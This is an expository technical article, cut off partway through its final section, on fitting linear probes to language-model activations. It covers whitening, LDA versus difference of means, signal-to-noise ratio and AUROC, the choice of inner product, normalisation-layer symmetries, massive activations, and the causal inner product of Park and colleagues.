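# Whitening and the choice of inner product when fitting linear probes to model activations

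## Linear probes, covariance and inner products

At each layer and token position, a language model computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation, where d is often several thousand. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation x by w·x plus a constant. Researchers fit the weight vector w to labelled examples, such as true and false statements, so that one class gets high scores and the other gets low ones.

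Researchers first used probes to find out which information a simple function could extract from a frozen network, and at which layer. Developers now also use them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) follows this change up to detectors of high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) adds misuse monitors already running in production. Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model computes anyway.

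Fitting a linear probe to raw activations gives a different weight vector from fitting it to whitened activations with the same labels. Whitening changes coordinates so that the data spread equally in every direction. Choosing between the two fits is closely related to a question in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026): "Should we use a linear probe or a difference of means?" The paper's answer depends on whether one wants the direction from which a concept is easiest to read (a filter) or the direction in which activations move when the concept changes (a pattern). Making that choice first requires some linear algebra, which also shows that for certain probes the raw and whitened fits are equivalent despite their different weight vectors.

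### Class means, covariance and whitening

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) is a typical small probing study. It uses n = 100 labelled prompts that put values in conflict, with one activation per prompt, taken at the last token before the model starts its answer. Each activation has d = 8,192 coordinates and comes from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The label is whether the answer went wrong in a particular way, which happened in 42 cases.

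The difference of means, δ, is the mean activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class. The within-class covariance Σ is a d × d matrix that describes the spread of activations around their class means. To compute it, one subtracts from each activation the mean of its own class, then measures how each pair of coordinates varies together, pooled over the classes. The within-class variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The total covariance Σ_tot uses the overall mean instead, so it needs no labels. For two classes of equal size, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the relation Σ_tot = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, where the second term accounts for the gap between the class means.

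For example, suppose the activations are two-dimensional and Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Each coordinate has variance 5, and the two tend to rise and fall together, so each class forms an ellipse stretched along the diagonal (1, 1). The variance is 9 along that diagonal and 1 along (1, −1), so the ellipse is three times as long as it is wide.

Whitening replaces x by z = Σ^(−1/2)x. Here Σ^(−1/2) has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). It sends the step (1, 1) to (1/3, 1/3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so it squeezes the ellipse along its long axis into a circle. The covariance of z within each class is the identity matrix.

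Two other common preprocessing steps, centring and standardisation, do less than whitening. Centring subtracts the mean, which moves the cloud without changing its shape. Standardisation divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. In the example, this divides both coordinates by √5, giving a smaller ellipse with the same proportions and a correlation that is still 0.8. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) notes that standardisation gives unit variances but leaves the correlations, and that whitening works with or without centring. It also notes that whitening is not unique. Any matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ whitens the data, and there are infinitely many, since rotating the whitened circle gives another circle. Σ^(−1/2) is the only symmetric positive definite one, and it keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the centred data in squared distance.

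The variance of real activations is spread much less evenly across directions than in this ellipse. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for its data, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Nearly all the variance lies in a small fraction of the directions, and whitening magnifies the remaining directions far more than these.

### Three ways to fit a probe

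The simplest probe uses δ itself as the weight vector, so its score is δ·x plus a constant that has to be chosen. Marks and Tegmark (2023) called this a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth* and used it on true and false statements. The same vector can be used for steering, which means adding it to a running model's activations to change what the model writes. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave Llama 2-7B-Chat questions such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun recorded the activation once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and averaged the difference over 250 questions for each behaviour.

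Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), introduced by Ronald Fisher in 1936, uses the weights Σ⁻¹δ, which account for the shape of the classes as well as their centres. Suppose δ = (3, 0) in the example. The second coordinate then has the same mean in both classes, so on its own it is useless for telling them apart. But it shares much of its variation with the first coordinate, so subtracting some of it from the first removes noise. The LDA weights are (5/3, −4/3), about 39 degrees from δ.

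*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two directions coincide if and only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that it lies along one of the axes of the ellipsoid. It also proves that their cosine is at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. In the example, the bound is 1/9 and the actual cosine is 0.78. The variance of real activations is so uneven that κ is very large and the bound is close to 0, which rules out little more than angles of 90° or more.

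Logistic regression models the probability of the positive class as σ(w·x + b), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. It has no closed-form solution, so an optimiser searches for the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) calls this the most common type of probe. When there are more coordinates than examples, some plane usually separates the training data perfectly. Scaling up the weights then always improves the fit, so there is no finite solution. Researchers therefore add an ℓ2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fixed the penalty's strength at 10⁻³ and compared the resulting probe with LDA and the difference of means, among other methods. *From Behavior to Mechanism* instead chooses the strength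 by cross-validation, and reruns the whole fit 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure the accuracy it reaches by chance.

### Signal-to-noise ratio and AUROC

A probe reduces each activation to one number, so one can judge it by how well those numbers separate the classes. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides the gap between the class means of the score by the standard deviation of the score within a class:

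SNR(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

Doubling w doesn't change the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation, since both double. Braun uses the absolute value of this ratio and calls it the discriminability index, or d′. The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect probe.

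If the scores follow a normal distribution within each class, the first quantity fixes the second. Take one positive and one negative example at random. The difference of their scores is again normal, with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, because the two variances add. The chance that this difference is positive is

AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. (When the classes differ in shape, Σ has to be the plain average of the two class covariances for this to hold.) Only the one-dimensional scores need to be normal, which asks much less than normality of the whole activation. Ying and colleagues checked this on language models and found 73% of the skewness values within ±0.5 and 79% of the kurtosis values within ±1. That is good enough for the formula to be useful, though a fair minority of cases falls outside.

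In the two-dimensional example, the difference of means has an SNR of 3/√5, or 1.34, and an AUROC of 0.83. LDA has an SNR of √5, or 2.24, and an AUROC of 0.94. LDA's weight vector, Σ⁻¹δ, maximises the SNR for any δ and Σ. The maximum is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which is the length of δ after whitening.

That optimum holds for the true δ and Σ. Ying and colleagues report estimated maximum SNRs between 22 and more than 2,700 on their datasets. An SNR of 5 is enough for an AUROC above 0.999. They computed these maxima on the same examples they used to estimate δ and Σ, so the values are not reliable forecasts for new data.

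### Displacements and weight vectors

δ and w are both lists of d numbers, and software stores them in the same way. They are different kinds of thing, though. A difference of means is a displacement, a step from one point in activation space to another. A weight vector is a rule that turns an activation into a number.

When the units change, displacements and weights scale by inverse factors. Suppose one coordinate is a length, converted from metres to centimetres. A displacement of 2 becomes 200, and a weight of 5 points per metre becomes 0.05 points per centimetre. The score is their product, so it remains 10 points.

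Suppose each activation x is replaced by Ax, where A is any invertible matrix. The difference between the class means, δ, becomes Aδ. To keep scores unchanged, the new weights w′ must satisfy w′·(Ax) = w·x for every x, so w′ = A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse. These two transformations agree when A is a rotation or a reflection, but not in general. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses this difference to prove that the only rule for converting weight vectors into displacements that gives consistent results under every invertible A is the one that sends every vector to zero.

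An inner product makes the conversion possible. It is a rule uᵀMv, with M symmetric and positive definite, that defines the length of a vector, √(uᵀMu), and the angle between two vectors, which are orthogonal when uᵀMv = 0. M = I gives ordinary Euclidean lengths and angles, while M = Σ⁻¹ gives lengths in standard deviations of the data. In the example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean length, but under Σ⁻¹ the second is three times as long because the data's standard deviation in that direction is a third as large. The two coordinate axes, which are perpendicular under M = I, meet at about 143 degrees under Σ⁻¹.

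Given an inner product matrix M, a displacement δ yields the weight vector Mδ and the score δᵀMx. Setting M = I gives the difference-of-means probe, and setting M = Σ⁻¹ gives LDA. Marks and Tegmark used δᵀx in general, and δᵀΣ⁻¹x when the new data came from the same distribution as the training data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a third option, the causal inner product, which takes M from the model's output vocabulary.

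Changing coordinates can unintentionally change the inner product. Transforming the data by A and then taking the ordinary dot product gives the score (Aδ)ᵀ(Ax) = δᵀAᵀAx, so M becomes AᵀA. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) describes whitening as one choice of metric among many. With A = Σ^(−1/2), M is Σ⁻¹, so a difference-of-means probe on whitened data is LDA on the raw data. In the example, whitening turns δ = (3, 0) into (2, −1), and rewriting those weights for raw activations gives (5/3, −4/3), which equals Σ⁻¹δ. Every whitening matrix W gives the same probe on raw activations, because WᵀW is always Σ⁻¹.

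Whether the two people at the start disagree depends on what they fitted. If both used the difference of means, they chose different inner products and their probes will rank examples differently. If both used LDA with a plain estimate of Σ, their weight vectors differ but give identical scores, because Σ changes with the data and the LDA formula accounts for that change. The same is true of logistic regression without a penalty, provided the classes overlap enough for a finite solution to exist. Adding an ℓ2 penalty makes the scores differ because, as Yao and colleagues note, the fit then depends on the coordinates, up to rotation and reflection. Penalising the squared length of w after whitening is equivalent to penalising wᵀΣw before it. Fitting a probe to 100 examples in 8,192 dimensions requires some such constraint, and therefore a choice of inner product.

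People also make the conversion in the other direction, often without mentioning it. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* counts steering as an advantage of linear classifiers, because one can add the learned direction to a model's activations. This treats a weight vector as a displacement, which assumes M = I. The steering may still work, but its success then depends partly on the coordinates.

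The choice of inner product also matters when comparing two directions. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses Σ⁻¹ to compute a whitened cosine between two directions at every layer, which falls from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30. Σ⁻¹ is the right matrix for comparing two displacements. As Ying and colleagues explain, two probes should be compared using the covariance Σ itself, because w₁ᵀΣw₂ is the covariance between their scores. Using Σ⁻¹ with probe weights gives the most influence to directions in which the activations hardly vary, where the weights have almost no effect on the score.

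## Whether the Euclidean inner product on activations is arbitrary

Fitting a difference-of-means probe to raw activations and taking an ordinary cosine between two directions both mean choosing M = I. Park and colleagues, who proposed the causal inner product, gave a short argument that a language model's outputs provide no support for this choice. The argument proves only that the outputs do not determine an inner product. It does not prove the stronger claims that the network's own operations do not use one, or that the Euclidean inner product is wrong for concepts.

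### The softmax symmetry

A language model computes next-token probabilities from its final activation λ. The logit of each token y in the vocabulary is the dot product of λ with that token's unembedding vector γ(y). The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides the results by their sum, so P(y) is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

Take any invertible d × d matrix A. Replace every unembedding vector γ by Aγ and every final activation λ by A^(−T)λ. The new logit is

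(A^(−T)λ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ,

which is the old logit. One can also add a fixed vector β to all the unembedding vectors. That raises every logit in a given context by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it, as Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, also notes. Since the training loss depends on the final activations and unembeddings only through these probabilities, it doesn't change either.

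The angles do change. Suppose the step from "king" to "queen" in unembedding space is (1, 1) and the step from "king" to the French "roi" is (1, −1), so the two are orthogonal and gender looks unrelated to language. If A stretches the first axis tenfold, the steps become (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their dot product is 99 and each has squared length 101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The gender and language directions now look nearly identical. Activations change in the opposite way, because A^(−T) shrinks the first axis tenfold. The activation differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of about −0.98.

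The same reasoning applies to any invertible matrix A, not only to this stretch. As with a probe's data, taking Euclidean inner products after transforming the unembeddings by A is equivalent to using M = AᵀA in the old coordinates, and every symmetric positive definite M has this form. So any inner product on the unembedding space is the Euclidean one in some equivalent description of the model. M has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, about 34 million when d = 8,192, and the output probabilities don't determine any of them.

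Some properties are the same under every A. For example, if the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", it remains parallel. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem showing that, under specific conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. A model's outputs can therefore be evidence that a concept has a direction, but they don't determine the angle between that direction and another.

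### The limits set by normalisation layers

The softmax argument concerns the last step of the computation, but most probes use residual stream activations from earlier layers. Each attention or feed-forward block multiplies the stream by an input matrix W_in and later adds the output of a matrix W_out back to the stream. If these were the only operations on the stream, the argument would extend to every layer, because the network would compute the same function if we replaced each activation x by Ax, each W_in by W_inA⁻¹ and each W_out by AW_out.

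Transformers also normalise the stream before each block, however. The usual method in recent models is RMSNorm, which turns coordinate x_j into

g_j x_j / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d),

usually with a small constant added under the root. The g_j are learned gains, one per coordinate. The denominator is the Euclidean length of x divided by √d.

A general matrix A changes this length by a factor that depends on the activation. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but stretching the first axis tenfold gives (30, 4) and (40, 3), with lengths of about 30.3 and 40.1. RMSNorm would then divide the first activation by a number 6.1 times as large as before, and the second by one 8.0 times as large. Because this factor varies, no fixed matrix applied after the normalisation can undo the change for every activation.

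Rotations and reflections preserve length, so they don't cause this problem. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that a network's outputs stay exactly the same if you rotate the token embeddings and the output of every block by the same orthogonal matrix, then undo the rotation in every matrix that takes its input from the residual stream. They call this computational invariance, and used it to compress models by rotating the activations onto their principal components and deleting the components with the least variance. LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its zero-shot performance with up to 25% of its parameters removed. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, derives the same symmetry and shows that it is global, meaning that all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream have to rotate together.

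Scaling the entire stream by one number also makes no difference, apart from the small constant under the root, because RMSNorm divides the number out. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling all preserve angles, so the freedom to change angles in the softmax argument does not extend to the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, at least if the architecture must stay the same and equality must hold exactly for arbitrary activations.

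The learned gains complicate this because they multiply the activations by a diagonal matrix, which generally doesn't commute with a rotation (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models so that 4-bit numbers can represent them, therefore first absorbs the gains into the adjacent weight matrices. This doesn't change the model's output, since a matrix multiplication follows each normalisation, and the model can then be rotated freely.

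The other complication concerns vectors after the final RMSNorm. If we divide the first gain of that norm by ten and multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by ten, we get a model with the same architecture and the same outputs. This change applies exactly the tenfold stretch that moved the cosine from 0 to 0.98. The angles between unembedding vectors, and between activations recorded after the final gain, are therefore arbitrary to this extent. The residual stream before the normalisation is unchanged. Anyone who reports a cosine near the output should therefore state whether they measured it before or after the gains.

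Older models often use LayerNorm, which subtracts from an activation the mean of its own coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the subtraction singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so not every rotation is harmless. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by building the subtraction into the preceding matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. Without that conversion, LayerNorm allows a change of coordinates that isn't a rotation. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to an activation, even a multiple that depends on the activation, leaves the input to every block unchanged but alters raw cosines. Subtracting the mean of each activation's own coordinates before computing cosines removes the ambiguity.

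The choice of basis is much freer inside an attention head. A head multiplies a query vector by a key vector to decide how much one token draws on another. Yao and colleagues point out that transforming the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by Λ^(−T) leaves this product unchanged. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates according to the token's position. In these models, the allowed transformations are limited to rotating and rescaling each pair separately, but they can still change cosines. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Probes on queries or keys have the same problem, unlike probes on the residual stream.

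### What training adds

Many sets of weights give the same outputs, but training is more likely to produce some than others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies how gradient descent might tend to produce those in which Euclidean angles are meaningful. In its simplified model, each concept is a binary variable. A token fixes the value of every concept, while a context fixes only some. The model learns one vector for each token and one for each context, and predicts tokens by a softmax over their dot products.

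Part of their argument for orthogonal concepts doesn't depend on coordinates. Suppose gender and language are unrelated, so that learning that a text is in French doesn't change the odds of "roi" against "reine". The logarithm of those odds is the dot product of the activation with γ(roi) − γ(reine), so if the odds stay the same, the change in the activation must have a dot product of zero with that difference. This product is between an activation and an unembedding, so the matrices A and A^(−T) cancel and the result holds in every equivalent version of the model.

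To conclude from this that two unembedding directions are orthogonal, we also need each concept's step in activation space to be parallel to its step in unembedding space. A stretch generally destroys that parallelism, but gradient descent tends to produce it. The gradient of u·v is v with respect to u and u with respect to v, so a gradient update that increases u·v adds a multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. The sum u + v grows and the difference u − v shrinks, until the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified loss, the cosine tends to 1 if the vectors start out mutually orthogonal and equally long. Large random vectors approximately meet that condition.

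In their simulations, with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of step was 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2-7B, they found that the average change in activation between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with matching token concepts than with unrelated ones, although the cosines were lower than in the simulations. This is fairly good evidence that the raw coordinates contain some information about concepts, since an arbitrary A would have disrupted the alignment.

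Jiang and colleagues also found that different concepts in LLaMA-2 have almost orthogonal unembedding directions, but this is weaker evidence. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in such a space is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. The directions would therefore be nearly orthogonal even if they had nothing to do with meaning, an objection that Yao and colleagues cite from earlier work. In the simulations, concepts were nearly orthogonal whether or not they depended on one another, so near-orthogonality doesn't show that two concepts are independent. The simplified model also has no attention or normalisation layers, and its theorems concern the vectors that enter the softmax, while most probes are fitted to activations from much earlier in the model.

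Weight decay gives a separate reason to expect the coordinates to carry information. It applies an ℓ2 penalty to the network's weights, or has a similar effect by shrinking them slightly at each step. In a toy case with one coordinate, where the unembedding and the activation are both free parameters, the values 10 and 0.1 give the same logit as 1 and 1, but their squares sum to 100.01 instead of 2. With more coordinates, the penalty is lowest when the activations and the unembeddings have the same matrix of second moments (here, products of pairs of coordinates, summed over the vectors). This condition fixes the inner product and leaves only rotations free, much as an ℓ2 penalty does for a probe. In a transformer, weight decay acts on the matrices that produce the activations, so the effect is likely to be a rough tendency at most.

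Adam, a widely used optimiser, treats the individual axes as special because it divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. If the starting weights are rotated, plain gradient descent arrives at the rotated solution, but Adam generally doesn't, because the rotation mixes the parameters. Jiang and colleagues report that Adam can produce a similar pattern of linear representations in their simulations, but they don't establish that it makes Euclidean angles any more meaningful. Favouring certain axes does not by itself give all of them the right scale.

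### A few very large coordinates

The case against the raw coordinates is that their sizes are very uneven. In many language models, a few coordinates take values far above the rest on certain tokens, which researchers call massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens and found values of up to about 400 on the first token (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, 2026). For Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump to a single layer with unusually large RMSNorm gains and feed-forward weights.

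Suppose one of the 2,048 coordinates of a LLaMA-3.2-1B activation is 400 and the others are all 1 or −1. The large coordinate accounts for 98.7% of the squared length, so two activations that share it have a cosine of about 0.99 even if their other 2,047 coordinates are unrelated. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by about 8.9, so the small ones enter the next block with magnitude 0.11 before the gains, instead of 1. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) finds that tokens with such large coordinates become nearly constant vectors after normalisation, and that the network in effect uses them as extra parameters. Euclidean length therefore has a function in the computation here, but one unrelated to similarity of meaning.

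The large values are also present in the layers where people usually fit probes. In Llama 2 7B, where Sun and colleagues number the attention and feed-forward blocks from 1 to 64, block 4 adds the large values to the residual stream and block 62 cancels them with values of the opposite sign. A result about angles at the output, such as the one by Jiang and colleagues, therefore can't be assumed to hold in the middle of the network.

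*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with showing in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity, and with correcting this by standardising each coordinate. The 2026 paper removes such dimensions in nineteen text encoders and finds that they cause the performance gap between cosine and rank-based similarity measures.

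Massive activations distort a probe less than they distort a raw cosine. They affect few tokens, often the first one, while many probes use the last. A value that is the same in both classes also cancels in δ. A probe is affected more by how much the large coordinates vary. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this on 2,048 token activations per model after subtracting the mean. The largest coordinate held 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five held 19%. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 9% is almost 370 times an equal share. This is still far below the 98.7% in the illustration, and in some of the models the effect is slight.

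Large coordinates may also serve a function in the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links outlier dimensions to predicting frequent tokens. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the models rebuilt the outlier inside that channel. The paper takes this as a sign that the outlier has a function. Sun and colleagues, however, suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making the models worse at language modelling. Even if a large coordinate is useful for prediction, it can dominate a comparison between two concepts unrelated to it.

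### What follows for the three conclusions

A model's outputs do not determine the inner product. This is a theorem that assumes only the form of the softmax step. For unembedding vectors, rescaling the gains produces explicit pairs of models that behave identically but have different angles between those vectors. For the residual stream, a similar example requires changing the architecture. A network that stretched its stream by A and normalised by a correspondingly adjusted length, instead of the Euclidean one, would produce the same text. The preference for Euclidean length comes from the architecture, so nobody could infer it from the text.

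Some of the network's own operations use an inner product on activations, and others don't. A logit pairs an activation with an unembedding, and an attention score pairs a query with a key, so neither requires an inner product within a single space. RMSNorm does compute a Euclidean length, and this affects interventions. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 100 increases the activation's length by 0.5%, so the normalisation shrinks the original components by about 0.5%. If the added vector also has length 100 and is at right angles, the length increases by 41% and the original components shrink by 29%.

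Whether the Euclidean inner product is wrong for concepts is an empirical question. The symmetry doesn't settle it, because it applies equally to all inner products and would count just as much against Σ⁻¹. RMSNorm doesn't settle it either, because it uses the length of a whole activation to set a scale and never compares two concept directions. Park and colleagues conclude only that there is no obvious reason to expect Euclidean calculations to be meaningful. Choosing one inner product over another takes a further requirement, such as their own, that concepts that can vary independently of each other should be orthogonal, or the requirement that a probe's score should separate two classes as well as possible.

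One reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, and its geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone who claims the geometry holds beyond that model has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do. A developer who monitors a single fixed model doesn't need to show this, as long as the probe works on that model.

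## The causal inner product: how it is derived, computed and tested

Park and colleagues require two concepts to be orthogonal if they can vary independently of each other. With a further assumption about the words in the model's vocabulary, this gives the inner product matrix M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Computing M requires no labelled data. The case for using this inner product depends on how realistic the assumptions are, and on whether it does better than the Euclidean inner product for reasons that don't apply to other kinds of whitening.

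### Causally separable concepts

In this framework, a concept is a property of the output, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes, that can change while everything else stays the same. Each concept has two values and a set of word pairs that differ only in that concept, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen") for gender. Park and colleagues assume that the output word determines the value of each concept.

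Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values corresponds to a possible output. Gender and English-to-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to both languages at once. The definition doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs, so gender and language would still be separable if French texts were mostly about men.

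Each concept W has two directions. The unembedding direction γ_W is shared by differences such as γ(queen) − γ(king). The dot product of the final activation λ with such a difference is a log-odds, so γ_W can serve as the weight vector of a probe on λ. Park and colleagues point out that if French training texts were mostly about men, a probe fitted to detect French could also pick up gender, whereas γ_W would not.

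The steering direction λ_W is the direction in which the final activation moves between contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". This move changes the odds of W but not those of any concept Z separable from W, so λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

An inner product on the unembedding space, with matrix M, is causal if γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every pair of separable concepts W and Z. Park and colleagues prove that Mγ_W then points along λ_W. The vector Mγ_W has a dot product of zero with every separable γ_Z and a positive one with γ_W, which are the two conditions on λ_W. Only one direction meets these conditions if d − 1 concepts are separable from W and their directions, together with γ_W, span the space.

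### From a random token to Cov(γ)⁻¹

In principle, one could find M by estimating the directions of thousands of concepts and solving for a matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible and use the vocabulary instead. If we draw a token uniformly at random, learning that it is French gives us little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They formalize this by assuming that, for separable W and Z, the random token's scores λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent, although the proof only needs them to be uncorrelated.

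Take d concepts that are all separable from one another and whose unembedding directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length 1 under M, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality then means

GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The steering direction of concept i is Mγ_i, so the covariance between the random token's scores on concepts i and j is γ_iᵀM Cov(γ) Mγ_j. By assumption this is zero whenever i and j differ, which gives

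GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. Since GᵀM = G⁻¹, it follows that Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D is the identity, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, and so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

The argument does not require D to be the identity. M has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, and the orthogonality of d concepts fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them, which leaves one per concept. Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing D, and they set D = I for their experiments. This choice measures each concept in units of its own standard deviation across the vocabulary. D affects only the length of the steering direction for concepts in the basis, but for other directions it also affects the angles.

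The theorem makes several strong assumptions. For LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, it requires 4,096 mutually separable concepts, each with a single direction. It also assumes that a causal inner product exists. One always exists for exactly d concepts whose directions form a basis, since M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹ makes those directions orthogonal. If there are more concepts than dimensions, a single matrix must make every separable pair orthogonal, and such a matrix may not exist.

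The assumption about random tokens applies to the tokeniser's vocabulary, not to natural text, where separable concepts may well be correlated. A vocabulary also contains many word fragments. LLaMA-2's tokeniser splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so "princess" has no unembedding vector of its own. Some tokens are both words and fragments, such as "est", which is a French word and a piece of "estuary". Park and colleagues can drop split words from their word pairs, but they say that the ambiguity of tokens like "est" can't be handled and adds a lot of noise.

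### Computing it, with an example

The computation has six steps.

1. Stack the unembedding vectors as the rows of a matrix and subtract the mean row from each.
2. Multiply the transpose of the centred matrix C by C and divide by the number of tokens, which gives Cov(γ).
3. Invert Cov(γ). LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 tokens, about eight per dimension, so there are enough vectors for an inverse to exist.
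4. For a concept W, average γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) over its word pairs (y₀, y₁), then divide by the length of the result under Cov(γ)⁻¹. This gives γ_W.
5. Compute the steering direction λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.
6. To go the other way, from a difference between final activations to a weight vector, multiply by Cov(γ).

The last step matters for probes because the matrix for comparing two unembedding directions is Cov(γ)⁻¹, but the one for comparing two final activations is Cov(γ). *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) therefore multiplies activations by Cov(γ)^(1/2). The corresponding transformation for unembedding vectors is Cov(γ)^(−1/2).

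This inner product gives the same result in every equivalent version of the model. If we replace each γ by Aγ, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the factors of A cancel in γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z. This invariance removes the ambiguity that the softmax symmetry creates for Euclidean angles. But it doesn't determine which covariance to use, because one that weights tokens by their frequency gives the same invariance.

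For example, suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with unembedding vectors (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (2, 2) for "roi" and (4, 2) for "reine". The gender step is (2, 0), the language step is (2, 2), and the Euclidean angle between them is 45 degrees. The mean is (2, 1), so the centred vectors are (−2, −1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (2, 1). Their covariance has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

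Multiplying the language step by this inverse gives (0, 2). The dot product of that vector with the gender step is zero, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product. The gender step has length 2, so γ_W is (1, 0) and the steering direction is (1, −1). Multiplying (1, −1) by the covariance gives γ_W again.

Now suppose all four words are equally likely and we add the steering direction to the final activation. The logits of "queen" and "reine" rise by 2 and those of "king" and "roi" don't change. The probability of a female word rises from 50% to 88%, and that of a French word stays at 50%. If we add γ_W itself, as someone using the Euclidean inner product would, the logits rise by 2 for "queen", 2 for "roi" and 4 for "reine". The probabilities of a female word and of a French word then both rise to 88%.

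In the same example, changing the entry of D for gender from 1, as the convention D = I sets it, to 4 gives an M⁻¹ with rows (5, 1) and (1, 1). Gender and language are still orthogonal, and the steering direction for gender still points along (1, −1). But the cosine between the gender step and the step from "king" to "reine", which changes both concepts, falls from 0.71 to 0.45. Cosines between partly related concepts therefore depend on a choice that the theory doesn't justify.

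The assumption about random tokens can also fail. If the tokeniser had split "reine" into pieces, only three words would be left, and the only French one would be male. Gender and language would then have a cosine of 0.5 under the inverse covariance, even though the concepts and their directions had not changed. A three-word vocabulary exaggerates the effect, but real vocabularies can have similar imbalances.

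### The original experiments

Park and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from a standard set of word analogies, including verb forms, plurals, and countries and their capitals. Four were pairs of languages, and the last was the contrast between common and rare synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs.

First, they checked whether each concept has a direction. They left out one word pair at a time, estimated γ_W from the others, and projected the omitted pair onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, these projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

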